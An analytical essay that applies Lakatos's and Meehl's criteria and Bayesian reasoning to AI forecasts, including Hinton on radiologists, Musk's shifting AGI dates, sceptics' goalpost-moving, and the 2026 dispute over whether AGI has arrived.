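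Forecasters who want credit for near misses in AI should judge their whole record the same way, including the forecasts that only just came true. The systems that won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad scored exactly the minimum for gold, so one mark fewer would have turned Yudkowsky's win over Christiano into a small loss. In Tetlock's study, experts whose forecasts had come true showed little interest in how close they had come to being wrong. Each defence may have been reasonable in its own case, but people who use them only after losing will end up with beliefs that no result can change.

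### Lakatos's test

Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to keep a theory after a failed prediction. He described a "hard core" of ideas that a theory's supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of assumptions they are willing to change. He still wanted a rule for judging those changes. Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists sometimes switch from one whole way of seeing their subject to another, which Lakatos compared to a "mystical conversion" not governed by reason.

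By Lakatos's rule, a revision is progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only explains away the failure. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, which led Galle to Neptune. This revision was progressive, and it gave people more reason to believe Newton's theory. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. His proposal was just as reasonable and testable, but nobody found Vulcan, so it added no support for Newton's theory. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

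In a 1990 paper, which *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025) summarises, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that a theory should have "money in the bank" to be worth amending after a failed prediction. He meant a record of predictions that would have been a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory were wrong. A weather theory gains no support from correctly predicting that it will rain in April. It gains more from naming the five days on which it will rain, and much more from giving the amount for each day. In terms of Bayes's rule, a result strongly supports a theory when the theory made it probable and rival theories made it improbable.

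Meehl also gave credit for near misses, provided the prediction was precise. Suppose a measurement can fall anywhere from −1 to 1. One theory predicts a value above 0, another predicts a value between 0.1 and 0.3, and the result is 0.4. The vague theory was right, but Meehl would take the precise one more seriously because it ruled out nine-tenths of the scale and missed by only a twentieth of it. He also wanted revisions to draw on the theory's own ideas, because someone who is allowed to add a new, unrelated cause after each failure can explain anything.

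OpenAI's explanation for its low score on ARC-AGI-3 passes this test, because it implied that a better memory would raise the score, and OpenAI found that it did.

A common objection to Lakatos is that he set no time limit for giving up on a degenerating theory. Such a theory can recover after decades, so its supporters can always ask for a few more years. Rubin (2025) notes that Lakatos concedes that the theories his approach deals with are not logically refutable. A missed date refutes a forecast regardless of what happens to the theory behind it, but if the forecaster keeps choosing new dates, there is again no set point at which to reject the theory.

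### Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already" (The New Republic).

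AI Forecast Ledger grades the forecast as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That is the wrong test of what Hinton said about performance, because AI could read scans better than people while hospitals hired more radiologists, for example if doctors were ordering many more scans. Employment is a good test of his advice, which was bad. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, and the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. The New Republic's writer, who works in the field, knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. Eight years after Hinton's prediction, some centres had imaging backlogs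 of several months.

The forecast about performance also failed at five years, at least if "do better than radiologists" means doing their job. AI is good at finding and measuring particular abnormalities, such as breast lumps, but radiologists do much more. In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*).

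The narrower reading is possible, but it fits badly with the rest of what he said. If AI was going to take over only image reading, hospitals would still have needed radiologists for their other work, and it would have been rash to stop training them.

He was right about the direction if he meant that AI would get better at reading scans, which it has and probably will continue to do. But demand for radiologists has risen, while his advice depended on it falling, and the American College of Radiology expects their number to grow by 26 per cent over 30 years. The longer deadline he mentioned, ten years, runs out in 2026, and radiologists are still in short supply.

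Hinton now predicts that AI and radiologists together will interpret most medical images. This partly passes Lakatos's test, because it implies different results from his old view. If AI simply becomes better than radiologists at reading scans, having a radiologist check its work should eventually stop helping. His new prediction suggests instead that AI and a radiologist together should make fewer mistakes than either alone. Trials could compare all three arrangements, and Hinton could say which result he expects by 2030.

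### Musk's dates

Elon Musk has predicted several times that AI will soon be smarter than people. The website Boys Who Cried AI lists forecasts he made in 2020 and March 2024, and Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reports another from April 2024. Tangermann, in *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be Smarter Than*, quotes him giving a slightly looser deadline that same week. Musk made his latest forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026*.

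| When Musk said it | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | Less than five years, so 2025 |
| 2022 | AGI | 2029 |
| March 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | 2025 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | "Probably next year, within two years" |
| January 2026 | AI that "might" be smarter than any human | End of 2026 |

In 2020 Musk named 2025, in 2022 he named a later year, and in 2024 he went back to 2025, so he did not simply keep postponing the date. His claim also became weaker, going from "vastly smarter than humans" to "smarter than any single human". He missed 2025, and more or less said so in January 2026 by speaking of such AI as still to come.

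Bayes's rule can show how many misses it takes to discredit a forecaster's belief that something is close. Suppose she gives each new date a 70 per cent chance, while a rival gives it 10 per cent. Each miss is three times as probable on his view as on hers. The ratios can be multiplied even if the misses have a common cause, because she chose each new date knowing that the last one had failed. The table shows the probability that her view is right, starting from even odds.

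| Chance she gave each date | One miss | Two misses | Three misses | Five misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 36% | 24% | 15% | 5% |
| 25% | 45% | 41% | 37% | 29% |

If we stop taking a forecaster's view seriously once we give it a probability of 10 per cent, that takes two misses on forecasts made at 70 per cent, four at 50, or 13 at 25. Someone who only says "could" can therefore postpone the same event for many years with little loss of credibility.

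The misses count much less against the claim that the event will happen one day. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI smarter than any human is possible and that, if it is possible, it has a 10 per cent chance of arriving by each new date. Three misses lower the 80 per cent only to 74. Critics who treat a string of missed dates as proof that such AI will never arrive are claiming much more than the misses support.

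Musk's forecasts of 2020 and March 2024 both expired in 2025, so they count as little more than one miss. If "probably" meant 70 per cent, a reader who began with even odds between him and the rival should now give his view a probability of about 25 per cent. For the end of 2026, Musk said "might". If that meant 25 per cent, another miss would lower the reader's probability only to 22 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if he had said "probably" again.

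The new dates do poorly on Lakatos's test. A later deadline is strictly a new prediction, but it only repeats the old one unless the forecaster has learned something that explains the delay. Musk's stated reason at Davos was the rate at which AI is progressing. That rate is high, but it doesn't show how much progress is still needed. The AI 2027 forecasters did better when they moved their dates, because they published measurements of the pace of progress and showed how they had used them. If Musk blamed the delay on a shortage of chips, for example, critics could check whether the companies with the most chips had come closest to the capability he predicted.

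### Moving the goalposts

Sceptics also change their claims after a missed forecast, which optimists call moving the goalposts. For example, a sceptic says that a machine would need real intelligence to do X, but once a machine does X, the sceptic says that X never needed intelligence.

Chess is the usual example. People stopped treating it as a test of intelligence soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and they were mostly right to, because Deep Blue couldn't do much else. They had learned that chess was a poor proxy for the general ability they cared about. But anyone who had said that only a generally intelligent machine could win at chess had made a false forecast. Dropping chess as a test is a good response as long as they admit the forecast was wrong.

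The Turing test shows how a proxy can be fairly discredited. Suppose someone once thought that a generally intelligent machine would pass 90 per cent of the time, and any other machine 5 per cent of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 18, which would raise the probability that a machine is generally intelligent from 10 per cent to 67 per cent. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, after it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of the judges. Hardly anyone thought it was generally intelligent. If a program that simple can pass half the time, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.8, and a pass raises the probability only from 10 per cent to 17 per cent.

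The argument works because both sides agreed that Eugene Goostman wasn't intelligent. If a sceptic's only evidence against a test is that the disputed machine passed it, he is assuming that the machine isn't intelligent, which is the point in dispute. An optimist makes the same mistake if he discards a test because his favourite model failed it. A test can also be repaired. Eugene Goostman's success is a good reason to distrust short conversations with inexperienced judges, but a much weaker reason to distrust a long conversation with an examiner who knows where language models go wrong.

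Whether a sceptic has changed the test after a missed forecast depends partly on when the criticism began. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so a sceptic who says so now isn't adding a new requirement. A sceptic who had treated the benchmark's games as decisive until GPT-6 Astra won them would have to explain the change. Sceptics should also apply the same standard to people. One foolish mistake isn't enough to show that a machine doesn't understand a subject, because people make such mistakes in subjects they understand.

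Sceptics can also replace an example once a model gets it right. GPT-4 later answered the easy questions that GPT-2 had got wrong, but sceptics can always write new ones. New questions are fair evidence if they are as easy as the old ones and sceptics find them as quickly. If sceptics have to search for longer each year, or choose harder questions, their claim is losing support even though they can still show a failure.

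Gary Marcus's views on scaling can be judged the same way as Musk's dates. In an October 2025 keynote at the Royal Society, he argued that the trend of more data and computing power producing smarter models had begun to fade, and cited GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4 (R&D World). He had predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and many people complained about it when it came out. He deserves some credit for that, though "underwhelming" is vague. But models have improved a great deal since, helped by the training in long reasoning that Epoch AI credited for the recent acceleration.

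Marcus could reply that this training is different from the scaling he criticised. By Lakatos's test, that would be a good revision if he used it to predict which abilities the new training won't improve and some of those predictions came true, but a bad one if he applied it only to abilities that had already improved. His bet with Brundage commits him to a list of abilities that he predicts won't improve, which is more than most sceptics have offered.

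### Whether AGI has arrived

In 2026 *Nature* published an essay by Chen and colleagues claiming that AGI already exists. Part of their evidence is that AI has passed the Turing test. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse them of reaching this conclusion by redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of tasks and environments, including new ones, and that high benchmark scores don't establish such competence because developers can train models for the tests.

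Turing proposed his test in 1950, about half a century before people began to speak of AGI. Someone who sides with Chen and colleagues can argue that if it counted as a test of machine intelligence until machines passed it, the critics are the ones who have changed the standard. The critics have a partial answer for the easier versions of the test, because the chatbot Eugene Goostman was fooling judges in those well before today's models.

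Quattrociocchi and colleagues' appeal to history also has a weakness. They cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This defines intelligence by behaviour, yet they go on to argue that behaviour is not enough, because very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Their example is an experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. The pigeons clearly didn't have general intelligence, but a different task would have shown that. The example shows that one kind of behaviour is poor evidence of general intelligence, which is a reason to test more kinds.

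A comparison of how people and language models judge news sources supports the critics better. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident. This difference in behaviour would matter in real work. The critics' economic evidence is weaker. The workplace automation studies they cite date from 2023, before the systems in dispute existed. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but this is itself an unresolved forecast.

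Some optimists have lowered the standard. R&D World reports that Jensen Huang told Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, by which he meant that an AI agent could create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman said earlier in 2026 that OpenAI was "70 to 80% there", and by September he said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had released a much better model in the meantime, so he may have been right to change his answer. But he gave no test either time, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from OpenAI's progress and how much from a lower standard.

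Forecasts of AGI should therefore be judged by the definition the forecaster gave at the time. The AI 2027 forecasters required AI better than the top human experts at virtually everything, and no system has reached that. Someone who defined AGI as passing the ordinary Turing test may already have been proved right. A forecast of "AGI by 2026" that gave no definition will be unresolvable when the year ends, and neither side in *Nature* can make it resolvable by choosing a definition now.

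Chen and colleagues and their critics disagree about how well these systems cope with unfamiliar work, and they could still make forecasts about it. They might agree on 100 jobs that no developer has seen, each predict how often AI will fail where skilled people succeed, and then pay skilled people to do the same jobs. Tetlock and colleagues found that the camps disputing whether anyone can forecast world politics decades ahead had also not said what result would change their minds, and each had plenty of ways to explain away an awkward one.
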